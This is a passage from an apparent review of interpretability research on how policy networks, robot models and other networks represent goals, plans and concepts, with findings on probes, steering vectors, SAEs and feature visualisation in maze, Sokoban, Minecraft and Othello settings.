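Swann and colleagues examined four of the 18 layers in the model's vision-language part. As in CoinRun, they found the clearest features in the middle, in layers 5 and 11 (counting from 0). Activity in the first layer closely resembled the input from the image encoder, while activity in the later layers looked more like that in the part of the model that generates movements.

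## How do the deeper layers of policy networks hold goals and plans?

Several policy networks hold goals and plans in their middle and late layers, in a form people can read and change. A goal is the object or place the agent is heading for, and a plan is a series of moves it will make later. Neither appears in a single image the way a coin does, so researchers label them by watching what the agent does afterward. Edits are easier to check, because an agent with a changed goal should go somewhere else.

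### Cheese channels in a maze

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network trained to steer a mouse to cheese in randomly generated mazes. The network has 15 convolutional layers with residual connections. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right corner instead.

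The mouse's choice depended partly on distance. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate at some square, three distances between cheese, corner and that square predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. The mouse was more likely to go to the cheese when it was near in a straight line, even when the walk was equally long.

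A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations. Mini and colleagues looked at these grids and found 11 channels that were active where the cheese was. They tested these channels by replacing their activations with those from another maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, using activations from a maze with cheese in the same place should not change the network's behavior.

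They did this in 200 mazes and checked the mouse's most likely move at the square where the routes separate. The move changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore mostly carry the cheese's location, but also something else. The 40% figure understates the effect of location, since a new location often calls for the same move and the mouse sometimes ignores cheese.

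Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations, a position in channel 55, to +5.5 often drew the mouse to the matching part of the maze. The researchers measured this with the geometric mean of the probabilities of each move along the direct path, a kind of average probability per step. In small mazes it was 0.647 after editing channel 55 and 0.695 after editing all 11 channels. At 0.647 per step, the mouse would follow a ten-step path without a detour only about 1% of the time, so the edit gave only partial control. Places far from the route to the top right corner were the hardest to target.

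Moving the real cheese redirected the mouse more reliably than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese. As with CoinRun's buzzsaw feature, the readable channels explain only part of the behaviour.

Mini and colleagues also subtracted the layer's activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this difference from the activations made the mouse largely ignore the cheese, but adding it a second time didn't make the mouse seek cheese more. Adding a similar vector for the top right corner attracted the mouse to the corner, while subtracting it had no effect. A vector can thus strengthen or weaken a goal's influence on behavior without being able to do both.

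### Layers that multiply instead of cutting off

The cheese channels show where the network represents its goal, but not how the weights compute it. ReLU makes this hard to work out, because one input's effect on a unit depends on whether the sum of all the inputs is above zero. Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, replaced ReLU with multiplication. In their bilinear layers, each channel has two filters, u and v, and outputs the product of their weighted sums over a patch of inputs x:

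y = (u · x)(v · x)

Multiplying this out gives a fixed weight for every pair of inputs, which can be arranged in a symmetric matrix. The eigenvectors of that matrix are a set of filters fᵢ at right angles to each other, and its eigenvalues λᵢ are their strengths:

y = Σ λᵢ (fᵢ · x)²

For example, if u picks out input x₁ and v picks out x₂, then:

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

If both inputs are 1, the output is 1 − 0 = 1. If only one input is 1, the output is ¼ − ¼ = 0. This is a conjunction, like those in GoogLeNet's circuits, but an analyst can read this one from the weights without knowing a bias or the typical size of the activations.

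The same method works for any combination of output channels, including one that a probe has found. Oozeer and colleagues trained probes to detect cheese at one particular square, using 2,000 mazes with cheese there and 2,000 without. They separated a probe's weights into combinations of channels and positions, then traced the most important channel combination back to the filters that feed it. The strongest positive filter responded to various patterns, but most of all to cheese. The strongest negative filter subtracted the other patterns and left the cheese. This combination accounted for only 30% of the variance in the probe's weights, and it took 16 combinations to reach 90%.

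Bilinear networks learned four games about as well as ordinary networks, so the design seems to sacrifice little performance. The agent also performed normally with only the two strongest filters kept for each channel, but this result is less informative than it looks. The product of two weighted sums never has more than two filters with non-zero strength, so the ablation left the layers essentially intact.

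The probes also show what happens to the cheese's position from layer to layer:

| Where the probe reads | F1 score |
|---|---|
| First convolution | 99.9 |
| Later convolutions and pooling layers on the main path | 99.9–100 |
| Main path after each of the six residual blocks | 99.9–100 |
| What the six blocks themselves compute, in order | 59, 69, 43, 0, 69, 40 |
| Fully connected layer | 68 |
| Action output | 81 |
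| Value output | 3 |

The F1 score combines the share of cheese mazes that the probe finds with the share of its "yes" answers that are correct. If half the mazes have cheese, a probe that always answers "yes" scores 67. The scores of 68 and 69 are therefore hardly evidence of any information about the cheese, and the differences among the lower scores mean little.

The cheese's position is a clear example of a concept that stays readable in deeper layers. Residual connections partly explain this. But the main path has two later convolutions without a residual connection, and the position remained readable after both, so their weights must preserve it.

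Whether cheese is at a fixed square is an easy concept to keep, however, because the cheese is a patch of a certain colour at a fixed place in the image, and a linear probe could probably read that from the pixels. The scores also don't show which layers use the information. With the entire last bilinear convolution removed, the agent could still solve mazes, though in more steps. This fits the idea that much of what it needs travels along the main path.

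### Shared channels for several targets

A network with only one kind of target can reserve channels for it. In 2026, researchers studied a network with several kinds of target, using the game Heist. The agent collects up to three keys, always in the order blue, green, red, and opens the matching locks to reach a gem. The researchers trained a network with five convolutional layers, modelled on the simplified CoinRun network, for about 800 million steps on an unlimited supply of levels.

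They first built a T-shaped maze and recorded the network's activations along the same walk four times, with one of the three keys or the gem at the end. The same channels were active for all four targets. Their average activation followed a similar pattern along the walk each time, but at a different level for each target. The correlation between the curves for different targets averaged 0.956 in layer conv3a and 0.931 in conv4a, the deepest convolutional layer they tested.

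If the level identifies the target, shifting the level should change where the agent goes. The researchers put the four objects in the arms of a cross-shaped maze without locks, so that the agent could reach any of them directly. They then added the same constant to every activation in a layer.

| Layer | Constant added | Object the agent collected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Blue key, 93% |
| conv4a | +4.8 | Green key, 94% |
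| conv4a | −5.8 | Red key, 52% |
| conv2a | +0.30 | Red key, 75% |
| conv2a | +0.40 | Gem, 12% |
| conv1a | Best value found | Gem, 50% |

The agent could still navigate the maze after most of these edits, although it more often collected nothing when the constants were extreme. Even such a crude change can swap one goal for another, but the constants don't follow the order of the game. The red key requires lower activations in conv4a and higher ones in conv2a, and the researchers could not predict which constant would lead to which object.

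The researchers found a possible explanation in the layout of the activations. In conv4a, strongly negative values covered the parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit, and the values around each object jumped to near zero when the agent collected it. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 at the end. The researchers call this pattern spatial gating. Raising all the activations makes the layer resemble a later stage of the game, when the blue key is gone and the green one is next. This doesn't explain why lowering the activations sends the agent to the red key.

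To test spatial gating, the researchers set the activations for three regions of the maze to zero. The agent then went to the remaining arm every time, although nothing blocked the others. It still avoided the zeroed regions when the objects swapped places. The signal therefore marks places to visit rather than kinds of object. Editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce this effect.

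This is the study's strongest causal evidence, partly because zero is within the normal range of the activations. It also helps settle what the negative values mean. The researchers describe them in one place as marking regions of interest and in another as suppressing future objectives. If the negative values suppressed an objective, removing them should have attracted the agent to that objective, but the agent stayed away.

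### What SAEs and probes found in the key-collecting network

Channels that respond to all four targets might be polysemantic neurons that an SAE could split into a "blue key" feature, a "green key" feature and so on. The researchers trained five SAEs on each of two layers, conv3a and conv4a, with four times as many features as channels. The features didn't separate the targets, and a single feature could still send the agent towards different objects depending on how strongly it was activated, as a channel could.

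This is weaker evidence than the researchers believed. They took it as confirmation that the sharing is how the network really represents its targets, but the SAEs explained nearly all of the variance and had plenty of room to copy the channels. With 128 features for 32 channels, an SAE can use one feature for each channel's positive values and another for its negative ones, and still have half left over. Most of the edits to single channels or features that redirected the agent also used values beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activity, so they show what the later weights can respond to, which may differ from what happens during play.

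Linear probes gave a clearer picture of how the layers differ. One set predicted the current target and another the direction in which the agent should move:

| Layer | Target | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| conv1a | 20.0% | 25.1% |
| conv2a | 96.6% | 42.7% |
| conv3a | 99.3% | 63.6% |
| conv4a | 97.6% | 51.7% |
| First fully connected | 87.5% | 62.9% |
| Second fully connected | 76.8% | 67.3% |
| Third fully connected | 20.4% | 21.1% |

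The researchers describe two stages, in which the convolutional layers identify the target and the fully connected layers turn it into a movement. The decline in target accuracy after conv3a supports this. The evidence about direction is weaker, since the best fully connected layer scores less than four points higher than conv3a.

The probe's scores for the first and last layers are also hard to believe. In the first layer, conv1a, it did worse than guessing among four targets, yet several single channels there reportedly identify blue keys, red keys or the gem with over 90% accuracy. A probe on the whole layer should do at least as well as the best single channel. Either the probe's training failed or the two figures measure different things, such as whether a key is the current target and whether it is visible. The last layer's score is similarly doubtful because the agent's moves depend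 on that layer, so it should contain some information about direction.

These findings come from one small network in one game, and mostly from one point in its training. Spatial gating was also present at other points, but the roles of individual channels drifted. The contrast with the cheese channels suggests that having several targets leads a network to share channels, but the two networks also differ in size and architecture, so the number of targets may not be the reason.

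### Reading a Sokoban plan square by square

In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent has to push four boxes onto four target squares. It can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The most-studied networks have three layers with memory, which run three times before each move. Every layer has 32 channels, each with one value for every square of the board. These networks have no built-in search procedure, but they solve more levels if researchers make them wait a few steps before the first move.

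Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used linear probes to look for the agent's plan. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto it and from which side. Another predicted whether a box would leave it and in which direction. The possible outputs were up, down, left, right and never, and the labels came from what happened later in the episode.

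The probes did far better than probes given only the board, and about equally well in all three layers. Adding the activations of the eight surrounding squares barely helped, so the network stores each planned move at the square it concerns. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate during extra waiting time, and in some levels a longer route that worked replaced a direct but impossible one.

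To test whether the agent follows this plan, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short and a long route. At squares on the short route, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations. At the start of the long route, they added the vector for the correct direction. The table gives the share of levels that the agent solved by the long route with these vectors and with vectors from untrained probes.

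| Layer | Agent's route | Untrained probe | Box's route | Untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for untrained probes are only a rough baseline because their standard deviations were as high as 38 percentage points. The trained vectors still worked better than the untrained probes in every layer, and the edits to the box's route worked best in the deepest layer.

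A probe can also predict a plan well without giving much control over it. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, a probe for which box the agent would push next had an F1 score of 74, but editing the activations along its direction had the intended effect only 5.5% of the time. The probe for box directions scored 86, and its edits worked 44% of the time. Because some pushes would ruin the level, a looser test counted an edit as successful if it worked for any of the three alternative directions, which raised the rate to 78%.

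Edits to the agent's own direction worked at most 21% of the time in that study, compared with more than 90% in Bush and colleagues' levels. The difference is probably due to the tests. Bush and colleagues gave the agent a second complete route to follow. The earlier study used ordinary positions, where the agent is often pushing a box and the plan for the box takes priority.

### How the Sokoban network builds its plan

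Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that much of the plan is readable without probes. They inspected all 96 channels of one network by hand and labelled 75 of them:

| What the channel represents | Channels |
|---|---|
| Future path of a box in one direction | 20 |
| Future path of the agent in one direction | 10 |
| Paths in two or more directions | 29 |
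| The next move | 8 |
| Positions of targets, boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No label found | 21 |

If a channel for "box moves right" has a high value at a square, a box on that square will later move right. Some of these channels cover the next ten or so moves, while others cover later ones. This lets the network store two plans for the same square, such as one box moving right and another moving down afterwards.

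Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps, letting the network recompute these channels from the current board. The share of levels the network solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to 37 randomly chosen path channels. The path channels therefore matter more even when the number of channels is equal.

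Editing the channels directly also steered the agent better than using probes. It worked for 86.3% of box moves, compared with 82.5% for probes, and for 53.2% of agent moves, compared with 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

Because the channels are readable, the weights between them are too. Suppose a box is in column 2 and its target is in column 6 of the same row. The box has to move right from columns 2, 3, 4 and 5. The first weights activate the "right" channel near objects on the board, in this case at column 2, where the box is, and at column 5, next to the target. Other weights then extend the path one square at a time, forwards from the box to column 3 and backwards from the target to column 4, so the two halves meet. Separate weights let a path turn a corner, but they are weaker, so the network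 tends to plan straight paths.

Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same weights that extend a path spread these values back along it, which erases routes that lead nowhere. If two directions compete at one square, the more active channel suppresses the other. When the researchers removed the weights that cause this suppression, both routes stayed active.

The researchers also used this account to get the network to solve a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, where paths are short. They multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, which made longer paths stable. They found the same kinds of weights in four other networks that they had trained from different random starts. Few other deep layers have such a complete explanation, although 21 channels still have no label.

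The last of the three layers is as readable as the first, and *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* reports four channels there that represent the next move. But the game makes these channels unusually easy to interpret, because each one lines up with the board square by square and people already know what a route looks like. A plan that didn't correspond to positions on a map, such as earning money and then buying a tool, would be harder to recognise.

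### Chess and Minecraft

Chess networks provide less direct evidence of plans. According to *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Jenner et al. found signs of looking ahead in Leela Chess Zero but didn't predict its future moves from its activations. McGrath et al. and Schut et al. found interpretable concepts in AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself.

*Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) examined VPT, a much larger agent that plays Minecraft, a game set in a three-dimensional world of blocks. VPT has 250 million weights and combines convolutional layers with a transformer. It learned from 70,000 hours of human play and then from rewards for making a diamond pickaxe. Feature visualisation showed edges, colours and simple textures in the first convolutional layer and more complex textures in the fifth.

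VPT usually starts by chopping down a tree. When the researchers placed a villager in brown clothes under some leaves and kept him from moving, the agent punched him to death in about 30% of episodes. A picture of the fifth layer's activations showed no clear boundary between villager and tree. This is consistent with the agent mistaking the villager for a tree, but the picture compressed many channels into three colours, which could have removed a difference between the two.

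Jucys and colleagues had limited success steering VPT. They subtracted activations for an empty field from those for a tree, multiplied the result by three and added it in an early transformer layer. The agent then punched the air even when there were no trees, but it could no longer complete its usual tasks. When they reversed the sign, the agent stopped punching a tree right in front of it. The edit clearly affected the "attack" action, but it disrupted too much other behavior to show that they had isolated a goal.

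### Goals and positions in robot policies

Robot policies built on vision-language models receive their goal as an instruction, so researchers can study where the network turns words into movement. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) tested five such models, mostly in a simulator. They recorded a model's activations during one task, then inserted them while the robot had a different scene and instruction. If the robot represents its goal as "pick up the soup", it should look for the soup in the new scene, but if it represents the goal as a position, it should reach for where the soup was in the original scene.

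In π0.5, the robot followed the recorded path in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. A real robot arm behaved similarly. With the object moved by 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials, even if that meant closing its gripper on nothing. Without inserted activations, it went to the object's new position. In two of the other models, the inserted activations determined the robot's behaviour only 52% and 57% of the time.

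The π0.5 result partly reflects where the researchers intervened. At every step, they replaced activations in the last two of the 18 layers that generate movements, so the new scene could have little effect on the output. The experiment shows that these late layers hold positions or movements, but earlier layers could still represent the object itself.

Other tests support this division. In π0.5, probes identified the goal with 76.4% accuracy in the vision-language part and 62.6% in the part that generates movements. In four of the five models, an edit to the vision-language activations made the robot pursue the right goal without any instruction, while random edits of the same kind did not. As in the key-collecting agent, the goal seems easiest to read before the network converts it into movement.

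Information about the instruction can also be readable without having much influence on behavior. In all five models, probes could identify the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy. Yet when Grant and colleagues told π0.5 *not* to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 trials.

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) compares SAEs with block-sparse featurizers in another robot model, MolmoAct2. The robot had to pick up one of two objects at opposite ends of a table. The researchers used an automated method to search for the fewest features that would redirect the robot to the other object, then tested these features in new scenes. "Effect reproduced" compares the features' effect with the effect of replacing all the activations at that location.

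| Where the edit was made | Blocks needed | Effect reproduced | SAE features needed | Effect reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun in the instruction, layer 3 | 2.15 | 83.8% | 3.50 | 81.9% |
| Camera image, layer 7 | 20.40 | 84.6% | 36.25 | 97.3% |
| Action output position, layer 23 | 1.00 | 99.7% | 1.00 | 98.2% |

The deepest location was the easiest to control, since one feature for the target's position was enough. The advantage of blocks is smaller than it appears from the counts, because each block contains three directions, so 2.15 blocks use more directions than 3.5 SAE features. The search selected features for their effect on the robot, so its results don't show that people could interpret a typical feature in layer 23.

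Researchers have also steered simpler properties. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) changed how fast a robot moved and how high it lifted objects, and *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) changed a robot's grip and which object it chose. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) separates SAE features that describe the current situation from those that predict later states or actions. The predictive features would be the closest robot equivalent of Sokoban's path channels.

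But robots may not have a clean feature for every goal. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) notes that a policy can succeed at its tasks without forming concepts that carry over to new situations. Consistent with this, Grant and colleagues found that removing a single SAE feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of the concept-task combinations they tested, depending on the model. This is probably because the models spread each concept over several features.

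## What evidence would tell the possible outcomes apart?

If removing an SAE feature doesn't change a robot's behavior, the network may not use the concept, or it may also store the concept elsewhere. Most tests of a deep layer are similarly ambiguous, but the four possible outcomes for an early concept would produce different combinations of results. The table shows the expected results for a vertical edge.

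| Fate | Linear probe for edges | Ablation | Weights from the previous layer | Sparse decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Scores well above a control | Removing the edge direction changes outputs that depend on edges | One large weight copies the edge feature, or a residual connection carries it | One feature responds to edges, as in the earlier layer |
| Composed | Scores moderately, because the new concept gives clues about the edge | Removing edges one layer earlier weakens the new feature | Edges and related features feed one unit in a consistent arrangement | A feature for the new concept, such as door frames, but none for edges |
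| Superposed | Scores well with many channels, poorly with any single one | Removing one channel harms unrelated outputs, while removing the edge direction harms mainly those that depend on edges | Edges and unrelated features feed the same channels | Separate features for edges and for the unrelated concepts |
| Discarded | Scores no better than the control | Removing edges one layer earlier changes nothing from this layer on | Weights on edges are near zero or cancel out | No feature for edges, and no trace of them in what the decomposition leaves out |

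### A corner, a dog and a car

Let a be 1 if an image patch contains a vertical edge, and b be 1 if it contains a horizontal edge. Two units could combine them as follows:

| a | b | ReLU(a + b − 1) | a + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The first unit detects corners. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026) gives the general rule, which is to sum k inputs and subtract k − 1. The second unit responds to either edge.

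Suppose each edge appears independently in half of all patches, and a probe has to detect the vertical edge from one unit's output. With the corner unit, the probe is always right when the output is 1 and right two thirds of the time when it is 0, so its overall accuracy is 75%. With the second unit, it is always right when the output is 0 or 2 and right half the time when it is 1, which also gives 75%. Both scores are well above chance, although neither unit stores the vertical edge separately. Ablation does distinguish the units, because setting a to 0 lowers the corner unit's output only if b is present, but lowers the second unit's output whenever a was present.

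A unit can also combine concepts while being shared among many combinations. Giving every pair of 100 features its own unit would take 4,950 units. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), Hänni and colleagues instead connect each unit to a random subset of the features and subtract 1 from their sum, so that the unit responds when any two of them are present. To detect a particular pair, the next layer averages the units connected to both features. Each unit looks polysemantic, but the layer as a whole computes clean conjunctions. As Shi and colleagues explain, this works only if few features are active at once. The proof guarantees that this arrangement needs fewer units only when the number of features is very large, and it doesn't show that trained networks use it.

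A unit that computes a + b is harder to interpret. It is a useful dog detector if a is a dog facing left and b is a dog facing right, but a mixture of unrelated things if a is a car and b is a dog. The weights, the responses and the effect of removing a or b are the same in both cases.

The difference lies in how later layers use the unit, whose output we can call u. For the two dogs, a later "dog" unit can simply copy u. To separate cars from dogs, the next layer needs a second unit, v, that is active only for dogs:

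dog = ReLU(u + v − 1)

car = ReLU(u − v)

For a photograph of a car, u = 1 and v = 0, so the car score is 1 and the dog score is 0. For a photograph of a dog, u and v are both 1, so the car score is 0 and the dog score is 1. Setting u to zero lowers the car score on photographs of cars and the dog score on photographs of dogs. If u instead represented a union of left-facing and right-facing dogs, setting it to zero would lower the dog score on photographs of dogs facing either way.

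If no later layer separates cars from dogs, the network treats them as one category, even if people find that strange. "Car or dog" would then accurately describe the unit.

### Controls for probes

A probe can score well because it has learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) checks for this by training the same kind of probe on random labels, which it can get right only by memorising them. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, gives the resulting measure:

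selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) shows how much this control can matter. Probes on six language models had an object's correct colour among their top ten guesses 82% to 88% of the time. But control probes scored 88% to 96%, so the first result was no evidence that the models represented colour. Probes for a word's broader category passed the same check in two of the models, scoring at least 93% on the real labels and at most 20% on the control.

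Linear probes tend to be more selective than non-linear ones, according to Belinkov. This makes it difficult to prove that a network has discarded a concept, because a linear probe can miss a concept that is still there, while a non-linear probe that finds it may have computed the concept itself. Barez and colleagues describe a compromise that scores probes on both accuracy and complexity to measure how easily a probe can extract the concept.

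Selectivity doesn't show whether the network uses what the probe reads. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites work by Ravichander et al. in which probes accurately read properties that the network didn't need for its task. Amnesic probing, from Elazar et al., tests whether the network uses a property by removing the probe's direction from the activations and measuring how much the network's performance drops. Removing one direction may leave other traces of the concept, so the analyst can train a new probe on what remains, remove its direction too, and repeat.

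If performance drops when a concept is removed from the activations, that is evidence that the network uses the concept, provided that the removal didn't damage other concepts. If performance doesn't drop, that is weaker evidence that the network doesn't use the concept, because it may have another copy. Another test replaces only the part of the activations that the probe reads with the same part of the activations from another image. If the output shifts towards what the other image shows, later layers use that part.

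A probe's direction can also mix features that the network uses with others that only correlate with the concept. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used SAEs to separate the two. Ablating features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed the model's output far more often than ablating the same number of features that mattered only to the probe or were chosen at random. This fits the Sokoban results, in which editing selected channels steered the agent better than editing along a probe's direction.

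In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023), Konz, Godfrey and colleagues used probes to follow an early concept through a ResNet-18. The concept was a contrast between fine detail and a smooth area, which GoogLeNet's high-low frequency detectors respond to. Probe accuracy for the contrast peaked in the third of the network's four main stages and then fell, while accuracy for "snake" rose through the last stage. Konz and colleagues suggest that the last stage combines the contrast into concepts related to the classes.

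But accuracy would also fall if the network discarded the contrast. To test whether the network instead combined it into class features, researchers could remove the contrast from the third stage and check whether any class features in the fourth weaken. The test set for this concept also had only 20 images, so each image changed a network's accuracy by five percentage points, although the results are averages over five networks.

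### Concept vectors that change between layers

Researchers also use a probe's direction to test whether a concept affects a class. They call this direction a concept activation vector (CAV). If v is the vector for stripes and a is a layer's activation, the effect of a small step towards "more stripes" on the tiger score is approximately proportional to:

S = ∇h(a) · v

Here h is the part of the network that computes the tiger score from a. The TCAV score is the share of tiger images for which S is positive. It measures how often the step would raise the tiger score, but not by how much.

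*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) found that a concept's apparent effect on a class can depend on the layer tested. In a ResNet-50, probes detected stripes with over 96% accuracy in every layer tested. TCAV scores from a late layer suggested that stripes make "tiger" and "leopard" more likely, but scores from earlier layers suggested that these classes don't depend on stripes. In a network trained on artificial images, the vector for crosses seemed to make the class "solid red squares" more likely in one layer and less likely in the next, although probes in each layer were more than 93% accurate.

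ReLU is one reason a concept's direction in one layer may have no exact equivalent in the next. Suppose a vector adds 1 to a unit before ReLU. If the unit's value was 3, its output rises from 3 to 4, but if it was −2, the output stays at 0. No single vector added after ReLU can have both effects. In the ResNet-50, the vectors for stripes in neighbouring layers matched better than random ones but never exactly. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that different layers represent different aspects of a concept.

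A CAV can also combine concepts. In one version of the artificial images, triangles were the only shapes that could be red. The vector for red seemed important for the class "striped triangles", which depends only on stripes and shape. The network had classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles correctly, so it probably wasn't relying on red. The vector for red also tended to point away from those for blue and green, because no object could have two colours, so it represented "red, not blue and not green".

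A vector can also encode location. When the example images showed stripes only on the left, the vector responded mainly to that side. Reshaping the vector into the layer's grid and calculating its length at each position reveals this.

Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing vectors in several layers, comparing those of related concepts, and making these position maps. Artificial images also let researchers vary colour, shape and location independently, which is much harder with natural concepts such as "dog's forehead".

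### Random networks and random dictionaries

An SAE can find features with clear descriptions even in an untrained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model described each feature, and the description was scored by how well a language model could use it to judge whether marked words in a text activated the feature. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped.

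A likely explanation is that the random network preserves structure already in the text. A feature that responds to a single rare word is easy to describe, whether or not the network does anything useful with that word. Heap and colleagues therefore also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. The spread increased with depth in the trained models but not in the random ones. Random networks don't always score so well. Random versions of small language models got lower scores, and earlier work on chess found much more meaningful features in trained networks than in random ones.

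Photographs also have structure that a random network can preserve. This probably explains why probes read object boundaries from the last layer of Sanghavi's vision transformer only slightly better than from a random network. The difference between the trained and random networks' scores at each layer is therefore more useful than the trained network's score alone.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) restricted the SAE instead of the network. In one version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. With one type of SAE, this version did about as well as the ordinary one on descriptions of its features (0.88 versus 0.90) and on editing facts in the model's output (0.73 versus 0.72). It did worse on detecting concepts from single features (0.66 versus 0.72).

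The directions in this version were less random than they sound, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to something the SAE has learned. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely in the same type of SAE, the editing score fell from 0.72 to about 0.56 and the share of variance explained from 0.85 to at best 0.57. The concept-detection score fell only to 0.67–0.69. Among over 70,000 features, some will match a concept by chance, so one good "edge" feature in a deep layer is weak evidence that the layer has a separate feature for edges.

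Korznikov and colleagues also compared trained and random SAEs on a CLIP vision transformer by looking at images that activated each feature to different degrees. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 were clearer than the random ones, but many in layers 5 and 7 remained ambiguous. This resembles the dip in human ratings for the middle layers of vision transformers, although they judged only rarely active features and didn't score them.

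### When a synthesised image misleads

A unit's feature visualisation can clearly show something that the unit doesn't detect in photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Don't trust your eyes* by adding a small circuit to GoogLeNet that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images. A unit could then respond to feathers in photographs while its visualisation showed a doughnut. They changed the visualisations of every unit in the last layer this way, and accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

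An ordinary network wouldn't contain such a circuit, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested the original GoogLeNet. They synthesised an image for each class and compared its activations with those for photographs of that class. On their scale, two photographs of the same class score 1 on average, and two of different classes score 0. The synthesised images scored close to 0 in the first two thirds of the network, and similarity increased only in the last third. The network therefore processes the synthesised "cat" image differently from a photograph of a cat in most layers, even though both activate the cat unit.

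This test covered only visualisations of the final layer, so it doesn't undermine the evidence for GoogLeNet's early curve detectors, which also passed tests with photographs and drawings. But an image made for a deep unit passes through more layers before reaching it, so it has more chances to take an unusual route through the network.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what the method can guarantee. Suppose someone knows only a unit's highest and lowest activations and the images that produce them. Without strong assumptions about the unit, no rule for predicting its response to other images is guaranteed to do better than always guessing the midpoint of those two activations. This is a worst-case result, and real units may be more predictable, but it helps explain why people who had seen synthesised images did little better than chance once the test images were less extreme.

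Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to suggest what a unit detects and other methods to confirm it.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

An SAE's features never add up exactly to the layer's activations. Barez and colleagues measure the remainder as:

U = Σ ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x, and x̄ is the average activation. If U is 0.1, the features leave 10% of the variance unexplained.

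This can make a concept look discarded when it isn't. If edges account for only 2% of the variance in a deep layer, an SAE with U = 0.1 could leave them out completely. SAEs can also miss rare concepts. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 known features of varying frequency. Four types of SAE all explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them frequent ones. The fourth, a TopK SAE, recovered 43%.

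Researchers can check whether the SAE misses a concept by training the same probe on x, on its reconstruction x̂ and on the remainder, x − x̂. If the probe can detect edges from x and the remainder but not from x̂, the SAE's reconstruction has lost them. When researchers edit a feature, they can also add the remainder back unchanged, so that any effect comes from the edit and not from the missing information.

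The same problem affects circuits. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of the variance in the behaviour it is meant to explain. A circuit can also score highly for reproducing the output and still be missing connections, as the vision transformer circuits showed.

### Othello as a test case

Nobody has a complete list of the concepts a network might use to process photographs. The board game Othello comes closer to providing one, because a program can calculate the exact state of the board after every move. Players take turns placing discs, and when a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, the trapped discs change colour. The networks receive only the sequence of moves, so they have to infer the state of the board.

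Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained a six-layer transformer on about 5.7 million random games on a 6 × 6 board. The transformer learned to predict legal moves with 99.6% accuracy. For each layer, Zhang trained an SAE on the residual stream and a transcoder, a similar network that reproduces the MLP's output from the MLP's input using a few features at a time.

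To interpret the features, a program searched for rules that predicted when each one was active. The rules drew on about 700 yes-or-no properties of the game, such as "the last move was on square 18". The table shows the share of features that the rules predicted almost perfectly (F1 above 0.99) or well (above 0.90).

| Layer | SAE, above 0.99 | SAE, above 0.90 | Transcoder, above 0.99 | Transcoder, above 0.90 |
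|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.8% | 50.2% | 58.1% | 84.9% |
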